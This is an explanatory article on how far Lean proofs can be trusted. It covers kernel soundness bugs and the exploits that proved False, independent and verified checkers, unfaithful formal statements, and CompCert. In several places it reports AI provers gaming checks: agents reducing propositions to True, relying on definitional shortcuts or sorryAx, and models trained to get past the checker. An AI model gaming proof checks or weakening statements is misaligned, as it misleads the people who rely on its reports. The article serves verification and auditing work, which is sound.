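**Results that depended on earlier tests (14806).** The kernel constantly tests by computation whether two expressions are equal. The test is sound, so it never accepts unequal expressions, but it is incomplete, so it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored successful results by grouping equal expressions. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it would then accept A and C as equal, even where testing them directly would have failed.

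That answer was mathematically correct, but the kernel could get a different one when it repeated the check. When the kernel creates a recursor, the rule for using an inductive type, it works out both the recursor's type and a rule for computing with it. A file could make the answer change between these two steps, so that the type and the computation rule disagreed, making False provable. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this bug, and nanoda rejected both. The kernel now stores an answer only for the exact pair it tested.

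**A doubtful case treated as safe (14807).** Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Suppose one proof of "there is a number" gives 2 as its example and another gives 3. If the example could be extracted from a proof, 2 would equal 3. The kernel therefore has to prevent data from being extracted from proofs, so it checks whether it is dealing with a proposition before it allows a projection.

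Sometimes the test was inconclusive because the expression did not simplify far enough to show what kind of thing it was. The kernel then treated the expression as "not a proposition" and allowed the projection. It should have rejected the expression as malformed, and now it does. The developers later fixed a second copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the kernel. Nanoda had also accepted the false proof, which suggests that two programmers can easily make this mistake independently.

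**A counter that overflowed (14838).** Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The count had only 32 bits, so on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a file could create enough references to make it wrap around. The runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use this to prove False. The fix freezes any counter that overflows, so that Lean never frees the object. The kernel's logic was correct, so checking it would not have revealed this bug.

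**Wrong arithmetic (14833).** Versions of the GMP arithmetic library before 6.3.0 give incorrect results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2. Because the kernel accepts the library's results, a wrong product could become a false theorem. Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer. By default, the kernel also does not compute numbers larger than 128 megabytes. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes, this limit is partly meant to keep calculations within the range that the library handles routinely.

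Shortly after the Collatz report, Selsam had also helped the Lean developers search the kernel using an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The search found more programming mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught, and the developers fixed them in six changes.

The developers then made the kernel verify, whenever it generates a recursor, that each computation rule gives a result of the recursor's declared result type. This check would also block the 14806 exploits, even if the equality test had another fault.

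According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the three faults that Selsam reported in August all need deliberately constructed input. They matter to anyone who accepts proofs from strangers or from a model whose training rewarded it for getting past the checker, but not to a team that compiles only code it wrote in good faith.

### Is the problem the bugs or the size of the kernel?

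De Moura treats the Collatz episode as a programming mistake that the developers fixed quickly, in a system whose basic design is sound. He calls proposals to restrict metaprogramming, the custom code that Kumar used to bypass the elaborator, misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad declarations wherever they come from. He also argues that a second checker was still worthwhile, since fooling both programs had required two separate bugs.

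The quick repair is evidence of good maintenance, but the one-hour figure is counted from the bug report, and the fault had been in Lean for months by then. Kumar published the false proof, and its conclusion was so surprising that people were bound to examine it. A model that came across the same fault during training would have no reason to report it, and a false proof of a dull lemma would attract much less attention. The stored proofs help because users can recheck them with the repaired kernel to see whether any relied on the fault.

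Paulson draws a different lesson, that Lean puts far too much in its kernel. On Machine Logic, he argues that it is better to derive what one needs than to postulate it. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types. The developers of Isabelle and the HOL systems instead derived these types from a few basic axioms, as the smallest sets closed under given operations. They also derived recursive functions, by proving that a function with the required properties exists. Paulson describes this work as laborious, but a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction, because every step still has to go through the small kernel.

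Paulson is also unimpressed by storing proofs for an independent checker, and compares it to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare doesn't work either when the first car breaks down. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

That last claim looks too strong. De Moura had written in March that nanoda caught an error in Lean's kernel in 2022. Two days after Paulson's post, he reported that nanoda had also caught all the mistakes from Selsam's first search. In that search, though, an AI found the mistakes, and nanoda only rejected the resulting proofs. This still matters to users, who need the second checker to reject false proofs regardless of how the bug was found.

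The argument about size is stronger. A kernel in the style of HOL Light has no nested inductive types, no special rules for projections out of proofs, and no large store of computed equalities, and it doesn't need a fast arithmetic library. It would have avoided the Collatz bug, 14806, 14807 and the danger from GMP. It could still have a fault like 14838, because HOL Light also relies on other software to manage its memory. The old bugs in HOL and Isabelle also show that even a short list of rules can contain a bad one.

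Lean's developers have since moved some way towards Paulson's view. De Moura (2026) wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are "very effective" at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel. Arthur Adjedj is renovating the official kernel and working on simpler ones, to make their rules easier to validate. De Moura also announced that Lean's distribution now includes four more kernels, so the developers are pursuing both remedies.

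The Xena post argues that Lean code carries an important signal, but that AI-generated code needs several tests first. In many cases, including OpenAI's release of 722 papers, nobody had run these tests systematically. The post rejects two simpler reactions to the summer's events: that a Lean proof is certainly correct, and that Lean's bugs have made its approval nearly worthless.

### A bet on whether experts would notice

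In September 2026, two formal-methods specialists bet $256, payable to charity, on whether a flawed AI-generated proof would pass Comparator and mislead experts for 48 hours within a year. The pessimist wins only if at least two experienced Lean programmers examine the proof and discuss it on Lean's forum. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

The pessimist in the bet argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that Lean is one of the most attractive settings for such training. The pessimist adds that OpenAI may have found some of its Lean bugs because models were cheating at proof tasks, rather than by looking for them.

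The optimist, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating. The disagreement is over how well a false proof can withstand inspection. An exploit usually gets past one particular way of checking a proof and fails when someone checks it another way. For example, Lean's elaborator immediately rejects the malformed type from the Collatz file if someone writes it back out as ordinary source code. Investigators can automate this test and run it on every declaration in a project. Code that bypasses normal checks also tends to be distinctive enough to find with a text search.

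The Collatz dates do not show who is more likely to win. Gopinathan's short proof of False came three days after Kumar's publication, more than 48 hours, but it is unclear when experts started looking or when they first knew that something was wrong. Readers were also likely to doubt the claim in Kumar's file.

A false proof would be more dangerous if it reached a conclusion that experts already expected and was part of a very large project. The optimist concedes that size is a serious worry, since an exploit that is easy to spot in a short file could go unnoticed among 100 million lines. De Moura already counts more than 50 million lines in one Lean repository, a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem.

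## Do several checkers, or a proved checker, remove the risk?

Two common remedies for kernel bugs are to run several independent checkers on the same proof and to prove by machine that a checker is correct. Both protect well against accidents. But if an AI system is searching for exploits, extra checkers help less than a simple calculation suggests, and the value of a proved checker depends on exactly what was proved about it.

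### Nanoda and the Kernel Arena

De Moura argued in March 2026 that, with several kernels in use, a false proof would have to get past all of them. Lean's developers described a second benefit in the slides for a June talk. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Joachim Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers, in January 2026. It had five checkers in February and 36 entries by late November, written in languages including Rust, COBOL and TeX, though some entries are variants of one program. Each entry gets the same exported proofs: 97 that it should reject, 150 that it should accept, and 30 with no agreed answer. The bad proofs include the Collatz exploit, and the good ones include all of Mathlib.

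Chris Bailey's checker nanoda checks Mathlib in 16 minutes of processor time, compared with 34 for the official kernel. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, it rejects all 97 bad proofs, accepts 148 of the 150 good ones and gives no verdict on the other two.

Nanoda has had bugs that the official kernel did not. An exported file lists the computation rules for each recursor, and a checker should work out these rules itself and compare them with the file. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* targets checkers that instead compare the file's rules with themselves, so that any rules pass. The test supplies a false rule for the natural numbers. Calculations with specific numbers still use built-in arithmetic and give correct results, but calculations with variables follow the false rule, and the resulting contradiction proves False. The official kernel rejects this proof,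 but Nanoda accepted it until Bailey fixed the bug.

Of the 36 entries, 27 accepted none of the 97 bad proofs, although some declined to judge a few. This is good evidence that they lack the bugs tested for, but weaker evidence about undiscovered bugs, because many of the tests are based on known ones.

### How much does a second checker add?

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both accept one false proof in a million. But if a tenth of each checker's failures have a cause that affects both, that shared cause alone lets through one false proof in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Adding more checkers with the same weakness would not lower this rate.

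John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million inputs. The programs were reliable, failing on about 0.07% of inputs on average, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

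The Arena's results look similar. Nine entries accepted at least one bad proof, for a total of 29 such errors. Six of the nine accepted the same bad proof, a test of recursors for nested types. If each entry's errors were spread at random across the tests, the chance of six entries failing the same test would be below one in 10,000. The six include two pairs in which both entries are variants of one program, but the error still occurred in four separate projects.

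### Why checkers fail together

Checkers often share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives directly from the official kernel, probably has some of the same bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". Carneiro copied the kernel's structure on purpose, so that a proof about lean4lean would also be evidence about the official code, but this resemblance makes lean4lean less useful as a second opinion. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes nanobruijn as a fork of nanoda that handles variables differently.

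Programmers who share no code can still misread the rules in the same way. Lean's checkers have no complete official specification to follow. In the forum thread *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) said there was "not much more to rely on" than the official kernel. A programmer who is unsure about a rule will therefore look at what that kernel does, and may copy its mistakes. Bailey's guide to writing checkers, *Type Checking in Lean 4*, makes the work easier, but an error in the guide could spread to every checker based on it.

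AI may add another shared source of errors. It makes new checkers easier to write, and according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, an AI agent wrote that entire kernel. The kernel accepts two of the bad proofs, including the test that six entries failed. Five kernels written by the same model in five languages may resemble each other more than five written by different programmers.

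The three faults that Selsam reported in August 2026 are a small test of de Moura's argument. Only one of them, 14807, also fooled nanoda. The reference-count fault could not, because nanoda does not use Lean's runtime. According to the Lean Language Reference, lean4lean probably did not have 14807, even though it is less independent than nanoda. So no single fault is known to have fooled all three checkers, but anyone who ran only the official kernel and nanoda would have been exposed to 14807.

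### When someone is searching for a false proof

The calculation above assumes that false proofs turn up at random. An attacker chooses them, so the risk depends on whether any false proof exists that all the checkers accept, however rare. The checkers are public, so an attacker can test each attempt on all of them before submitting anything.

An attacker who has found a bug in each checker still needs a single false step that both accept, though not necessarily for the same reason. If a file contains one false step that exploits Lean's kernel and another that exploits nanoda, each checker rejects the step aimed at the other. Lean's kernel and the old version of nanoda both accepted a false step in the Collatz file, because the kernel skipped a check and nanoda got the same check wrong.

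Each additional checker rules out some of these steps and makes the search harder. Nobody can reliably estimate how much harder, and multiplying the checkers' failure rates doesn't give a valid estimate.

### What Gödel's theorem rules out

A verified checker has a machine-checked proof of correctness. "Correctness" can cover two separate claims, and a user needs both. Conformance means that the program accepts only proofs in which the rules allow every step, which excludes implementation errors. Consistency means that the rules never allow a proof of False, which excludes errors in the theory.

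By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and its axioms can be listed by a program.

Suppose someone used Lean, with no extra axioms, to prove that a Lean checker accepts every correct proof and never accepts a proof of False. Together these facts would imply that Lean's logic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the proof could then exist only if Lean's logic were inconsistent. (The condition about accepting every correct proof matters, because it is easy to prove that a checker which rejects everything never accepts a proof of False.)

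The theorem allows a proof of conformance that does not depend on consistency. It also allows a proof of consistency in a stronger system. In 2006 John Harrison, who created HOL Light, used the program to prove that its own logic is consistent when the axiom that an infinite set exists is removed. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets.

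### Milawa and Candle

Milawa is a proof assistant that Jared Davis built for a 2009 doctoral thesis. Its kernel is about 2,000 lines of Lisp. A user can replace the kernel's checker with a more powerful one, but only after the existing checker has accepted a proof that everything the new one accepts was already provable.

Magnus Myreen and Davis later used HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, to prove that Milawa prints only true statements. Their proof covers the logic, the kernel's source code and the machine code of the Lisp system that runs it. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, so they did not have to assume that Milawa's logic was consistent. The proof still relies on HOL4 and their description of the processor being correct.

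In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, which does the same for a much more widely used logic. Candle is a version of HOL Light that runs on the verified CakeML compiler. They proved in HOL4 that any theorem Candle's machine code prints is true in the standard interpretation of HOL Light's logic.

This time the two logics are about equally strong, so Gödel's theorem rules out an unconditional proof. The result assumes that there is a universe of sets which obeys the usual axioms and contains an infinite set. Few mathematicians would object to this assumption. A more practical limitation is that Candle checks HOL Light proofs, while most AI-written proofs are in Lean, whose logic is different and stronger.

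### MetaRocq and Lean4Lean

The 2020 proof about Rocq's checker came from the MetaRocq project. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker in Rocq and proved, also in Rocq, that it accepts a term only if Rocq's rules allow it. A later version adds a proof that the checker never rejects a term the rules allow.

The checker has to run computations inside proofs, and Rocq accepts only functions that always finish. The team therefore had to assume that every computation in a well-typed Rocq term finishes. Rocq cannot prove this assumption, because it implies that Rocq's logic is consistent. The team also trusted without proof Rocq's test for recursive functions, which contained the 2013 bug. As Carneiro notes, MetaRocq can't yet check Rocq's standard library, because it does not support two features that the library uses.

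For Lean4Lean, Carneiro first wrote a complete checker that can handle Mathlib, and then started to prove it correct. The proof doesn't have to show that the checker would always finish without a limit, because a counter stops the program with an error after 1,000 nested calls. Lean would need a limit like this anyway, since some of its computations are known to run forever.

Carneiro has proved that the main functions, which compute types, simplify expressions and test whether two expressions are equal, conform to a written list of rules. The unfinished parts are important:

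- Inductive types and projections. The Collatz bug, 14806 and 14807 all involved one or the other, so the finished part of the proof would not have ruled them out.
- Adding a declaration to the environment. The present theorems describe a checker whose environment never changes, but a real one adds every theorem it accepts.
- Uniqueness of types, the claim that any two types of the same expression are definitionally equal. Carneiro's 2019 thesis contained a proof of this, but one of its lemmas is wrong. Carneiro still expects the claim to be true, and the correctness proof needs some form of it.

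The attempt has already exposed a soundness bug, which Carneiro found when he could not prove one of the theorems. Lean stores a number with each expression that indicates whether the expression contains unbound variables, so that the kernel can skip work when there are none. The number has a fixed size, and when it overflowed, Lean printed an error message and continued with the value zero, which means "no unbound variables".

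Carneiro exploited a version of this fault in universe levels. The formula max(0, u) equals u, and nesting it about 17 million times changes nothing mathematically. But the overflow made Lean treat the result as if it did not contain u, so the result stayed the same whatever the value of u. Lean then treated two different universe levels as equal, which leads to a contradiction. Ordinary tests were unlikely to include such a formula. Lean now crashes instead of continuing, but this fix does not fit neatly into Carneiro's proof, part of which still relies on an assumption that Carneiro calls unsound.

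All of this concerns conformance. As for consistency, Carneiro showed in his thesis that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is consistent. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. The argument predates Lean 4 and doesn't directly cover Lean 4's nested types or its new rule for structures.

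Lean4Lean is unfinished, but it already gives developers of other checkers a precise list of rules to follow instead of the official kernel's behaviour. This should make them less likely to misread the rules in the same way. Anyone relying on the kernels that Lean now ships as verified should also check which rules the proofs cover and what those proofs assume.

### Translating complicated declarations away

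Another approach is to give the kernel fewer rules by translating complicated declarations into simpler ones and checking those. For a tree type whose branches form a list of trees, a translator can define a single, simpler type that labels each tree "tree" and each list of trees "list". It then defines the original tree type as the members labelled "tree", and builds its constructors and recursor from those of the simpler type. The checker has to confirm that these definitions have the expected types and obey the expected equations.

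The translator doesn't need to be trusted, because if it makes a mistake, the definitions fail the check and the user loses a valid proof instead of accepting a false one. Isabelle and the HOL systems have long treated inductive types similarly. Lean 3 did so for nested types, but Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel for speed. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of any Lean 3 release, though nobody was searching with today's AI systems.

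A new checker, lean-inductive-models, revives the idea. It caught both exploits of 14806. In the Lean Kernel Arena it gives the right answer on all 247 tests that have one, and takes only 7% longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib. It still has to compare expressions and do arithmetic correctly, and because it is a Lean program, it also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime.

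## Does the checked statement say what people think it says?

Even a perfect kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, and adding a second checker or a verified one does not help. A formal statement is faithful if it means what its readers take it to mean. After the Navier-Stokes proof, a reader of Computational Complexity asked around and came to think that a wrongly written statement was more likely than a bug in Lean.

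### A theorem about primes that equal 4

The university course notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* use the claim "every prime above 2 is odd" as an example. A faithful version in Lean is:

`∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p`

In words, for every natural number p, if p is prime and 2 is less than p, then p is odd. Lean also accepts this theorem:

`theorem primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p`

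The name sounds right, p is still a prime number, and the conclusion is still that p is odd. But the hypothesis `h` is that p equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the two hypotheses contradict each other and anything follows from them. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. The proof takes one line, which substitutes 4 for p and has Lean compute that 4 is not prime. The same line would prove that p is even. `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual, because the proof is valid.

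To catch this, a reader has to ignore the theorem's name, which Lean doesn't check against the statement, and check whether any object satisfies all the hypotheses at once. A quick test is to try using the theorem. Applying the faithful version to 7 requires showing that 7 is prime and that 2 < 7, while applying the other version requires showing that 7 = 4.

Real cases are harder to spot. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. The problem involved the smallest period N of a sequence, and the Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and under Lean's definition every sequence has period 0, since shifting it by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could satisfy the hypotheses, so a prover could finish the problem without doing any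 combinatorics.

### Other ways to prove the wrong thing

A formal statement can differ in meaning from the textbook statement it translates because the library defines a term differently. Functions in Lean return a value for every input, so Mathlib fills in arbitrary values where mathematicians would say "undefined". Dividing by zero gives 0, as does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers, and a matrix with no inverse has the zero matrix as its "inverse". *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a textbook, which says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. An AI agent translated this almost word for word. The formal statement is false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets its hypotheses but does not contain the identity.

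A definition that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because a false statement can't be proved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) mentions a formalisation in kinetic theory, the study of large numbers of moving particles, in which one statement was about a class of test functions. Only the zero function met the definition of that class, so the statement was trivially true. Lean accepted it, and a human reviewer caught the problem. The paper also cites a group of AI research agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition. An axiom check doesn't reveal this, because the shortcut changes what the statement means rather than how the agents proved it.

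A formal statement can be easier to prove than the problem it is meant to express. A formal version of Erdős's problem 124 was weaker than the question Erdős meant to ask, and nobody noticed until Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of it. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model formalised a problem whose answer is 129 as "there is a number that is greater than 125 and equal to 129". AI agents working on software also weaken statements. An audit in *CompCert4Lean* (2026) found 1,091 propositions reduced to `True` in an AI-made port of a verified compiler.

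In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Within a week, Logical Intelligence had formalised the paper. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes the Xena blog, read the result with a colleague. According to Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), the Lean code proved that a deep theorem of number theory implies the counterexample. The code assumed that theorem, which takes more than 100 pages to prove. The result was sound and useful, but it did not prove that the counterexample exists. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI produced a version with no such hypothesis, after the company's Sol model had written 1.2 million lines of Lean.

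A proof can rely on an axiom just as it can on a hypothesis, but the axiom doesn't appear in the theorem's statement. If a problem file declares the desired conclusion as an axiom, any prover can "solve" the problem by citing it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' tools flagged unsound axioms 199 times in ProverBench, DeepSeek's collection of 325 problems.

Some proof assistants can display a correctly proved theorem in a form that reads as a false one. In Rute's example, Lean printed a true statement about multiplication with a plus sign, as "1 + 0 = 0". Wiedijk calls this weakness Pollack-inconsistency, after the computer scientist Robert Pollack. It matters most to people who read only what the system prints. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams complained that the field had no accepted process for checking finished formalisations and proposed independent audits, using the proof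 of the Kepler conjecture as the test case.

### How often are formal statements wrong?

The rates depend heavily on who wrote the statements and when. Zhang and colleagues asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2, with search tools and access to Lean's error messages, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers checked every rejected translation and confirmed 54 errors, more than a quarter of the translations that compiled.

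Giving the agent access to Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but nearly half of that gain consisted of statements that failed the judges' test. An agent that keeps editing a statement until it compiles can easily lose the original meaning.

Newer models do much better on the same textbooks. In one attempt without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced code that compiled for about 95% of the statements. A judge model rejected 54 of these translations, but a closer review by other models attributed only four of the 54 rejections to translation errors. Most of the rest were mistakes by the judge, an older model than those it graded. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the textbooks are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Still, most of the risk no longer lies in translating textbook theorems.

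Research mathematics is harder to state formally, even for experts. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand. They mostly chose papers whose statements looked easiest to formalise, and they reviewed each formal statement in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found errors in 11 of the 50. Another seven matched the paper, but the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. The team fixed all of these before release. They also report that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, mostly of open problems, had needed 511 corrections by October 2026, or about one for every seven statements.

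Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated tests on 13 versions of five well-known benchmarks and found 398 defects that Lean could confirm, such as a statement with a counterexample or one with contradictory hypotheses. The total is not an error rate, because many of the versions contain the same problems and the tests can't detect a statement that is reasonable but different from the original. The defects distort scores in both directions. Two AI provers had failed on 20 statements that were impossible to prove. After the team corrected those statements, one prover solved three of them and the other solved two. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered scores.

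People sometimes cite another figure alongside these, from an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs. It is a good argument for checking axioms, but it doesn't show how often statements are unfaithful. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) tested the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model on PutnamBench, with a search method that made 128 attempts at each problem. Lean compiled proofs for 44 of the 659 problems, and a scan for the word `sorry` found nothing. `#print axioms` then showed that 19 of the 44 depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, apparently through the `apply?` fault that Lean users had found in the same family of models. The same audit found no such proofs from two other AI provers. The benchmark had fixed the statements in advance, so none of the 19 proved the wrong theorem.

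### How much did people have to read in 2026?

The large AI proofs of 2026 show that the length of a proof has little to do with how much a person must check.

| Result | Size of the proof | What has to match the intended claim |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to a question of Grothendieck | 1,076 lines of Lean | One statement |
| OpenAI's ten results | 249 pages, with Lean versions | Twelve statements |
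| Invariant subspace problem | 55,855 definitions and theorems, including library material | Three statements |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines of Lean | One statement |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | One statement |

The smallest of these took Buzzard under five minutes. In July, a colleague sent him an AI-written argument that answered a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck about group schemes, which are objects in algebraic geometry. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for Lean code. He scanned the code for anything that might damage his computer, confirmed that the statement was the right one and used only concepts from Mathlib, and compiled the code. The check was quick because other mathematicians had already reviewed Mathlib's definitions. If the file had contained its own definition of group schemes, he would have had to study that first.

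OpenAI published ten results on 1 August. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that the release lists twelve main theorems with their exact names in the code, so a reader can compare twelve statements instead of working through 249 pages. The reader also has to check the definitions each statement uses. When OpenAI released the code, it gave the review status as "agent-reviewed".

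By late August, volunteers had written 18 assessments of individual chapters. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) found no confirmed serious error in any main result, though the reviews varied in depth and only some of them checked the match with the Lean statements. Such a comparison also requires an accurate copy of the informal statement. One reviewer reported an error that turned out not to exist, because software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, changing the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was correct for the altered formula.

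Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the advertised achievement from the theorem in Lean and the theorem in the paper. Navier-Stokes shows why the advertised achievement needs its own check. OpenAI proved that a fluid can develop a singularity when a smooth outside force drives it, but most people who say "the Navier-Stokes problem" mean the version without a force. Lean finished checking the proof within a day after the agents completed it, but according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, mathematicians were still comparing the Lean statement with the claim later in September.

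The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check, even though its proof is the longest. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. There was no paper to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. But Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

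The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had written a separate file that contains only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, which several checkers accepted. Torres describes the release as a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, so relying on the generalised one requires a comparison for that statement too.

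Anthropic released its own formal statements for the invariant subspace problem in December, along with the proof. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Mathematicians have known for decades that the answer is no for some Banach spaces. The open case concerned Hilbert spaces, which also have a notion of angle, so proving a formal statement about the wrong kind of space would have given a result that was already known. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) expanded every term in the statements down to Mathlib's definitions and confirmed that the space was a Hilbert space. The auditors also wrote their own version of the statement, rebuilt the proof in isolation, and ran it through three kernels.

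The word "closed" matters as much as the type of space. For any operator T and any nonzero vector x, the vectors x, Tx, T²x and so on span a subspace that T maps into itself. This subspace is never the whole space, so no counterexample could exist without the word "closed". The audit included controls for this case.

### Four ways to check a statement

**It is safer for a person to write the theorem statement before an AI proves it.** The mathematician Terence Tao warns that a Lean proof can be worthless as a certificate if its statement contains a subtle error, and that the risk is greater when an AI also wrote the statement. A challenge file like Comparator's keeps the prover from changing the statement, but it can't correct mistakes made in writing the statement or a theorem that is wrong in the original paper. Browning and colleagues' 11 errors in 50 show that mistakes in writing statements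 are common even after expert review.

One way to check a definition is to prove test lemmas, which are facts that should hold if the definition is right. Mathlib defines the zeta function in an unfamiliar way, but also proves that the function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. Complex analysis shows that only one function has both properties, apart from its value at s = 1, and the formal Riemann hypothesis excludes that point. A reader who trusts the two lemmas therefore doesn't need to study the definition.

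The same method catches vacuity if the author proves that at least one object satisfies all the hypotheses. This is impossible for a theorem about primes that equal 4. In the kinetic theory project, a lemma saying that the class of test functions contains something other than zero would have exposed the fault. However, these lemmas test the parts of a theorem's statement, not the statement as a whole. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a hand check of seven AI formalisations, one of which stated only half of an "if and only if". Every definition in such a statement can pass its tests even though the statement is incomplete.

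Two people or models can separately translate the same claim into Lean, which can then check that each version implies the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted, and an automated search proved 113 pairs equivalent. The other 70 remained undecided, because failing to find a proof of equivalence does not show that two statements differ.

If two versions of a statement have both been proved, each trivially implies the other, so comparing them is informative only if the proof of one version uses the other. Zhang and colleagues checked for this. A second translation also doesn't help when both translators misread the source in the same way. Browning and colleagues found that papers often say "the Fourier transform" or "a solution" and leave experts to infer which of several definitions applies. Two translators with the same background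 or training data may well choose the same wrong definition.

**The Lean statement can be restated in simpler terms.** A model that has not seen the original claim can translate the Lean back into English, and a person can compare the translation with what was intended. This takes little effort and can reveal a missing hypothesis. But nothing proves that the English matches the Lean, and a model that recognises a famous theorem may describe that theorem instead of the slightly different one in the file. A safer method is to write a second Lean statement using only basic, familiar definitions and prove that it follows from the first. The reader then needs to understand only the second statement. This deals with unusual definitions and misleading notation, as in the audit of the invariant subspace proof, but someone still has to read the simpler statement correctly.

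Careful readers can disagree widely about whether a statement is faithful. Three people graded the faithfulness of the matrix statement that fails for the zero matrix, and gave it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' tests of AI reviewers, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. That is good enough for a first screening if people have time to sort out the false alarms.

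Trying to prove a statement is another way to test whether it means what was intended, and AI has made this easy to do. A surprisingly short proof suggests that the statement is too weak, which is how people found the fault in Erdős's problem 124. A quick disproof suggests that a hypothesis is missing. The test works less well for the results people most want to trust. If a wrong statement is about as hard to prove as the right one, the length of its proof won't reveal the mistake.

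## What did CompCert prove, and where did bugs remain?

When a theorem is about a program, the specification is the statement people have to get right. One of the best-studied verified programs is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote and proved correct in Rocq. Since its release in 2008, other researchers have spent years looking for bugs in it.

Most compilers rewrite a program to make it faster as they translate it into machine instructions, and a mistake in a rewrite can change what the program does without warning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported hundreds of compiler bugs. In one, a version of the popular compiler GCC produced a function that evaluated 1 > 255 as true. Such bugs also undermine proofs about source code, because the processor runs only the compiler's output.

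### What the theorem promises

Let Beh(p) be the set of observable behaviours that the rules of C allow for a source program p, and let Beh(a) be the set of behaviours that an assembly program a can have. For all p and a, CompCert's main theorem is:

if compile(p) = OK(a) and p has no undefined behaviour, then Beh(a) ⊆ Beh(p).

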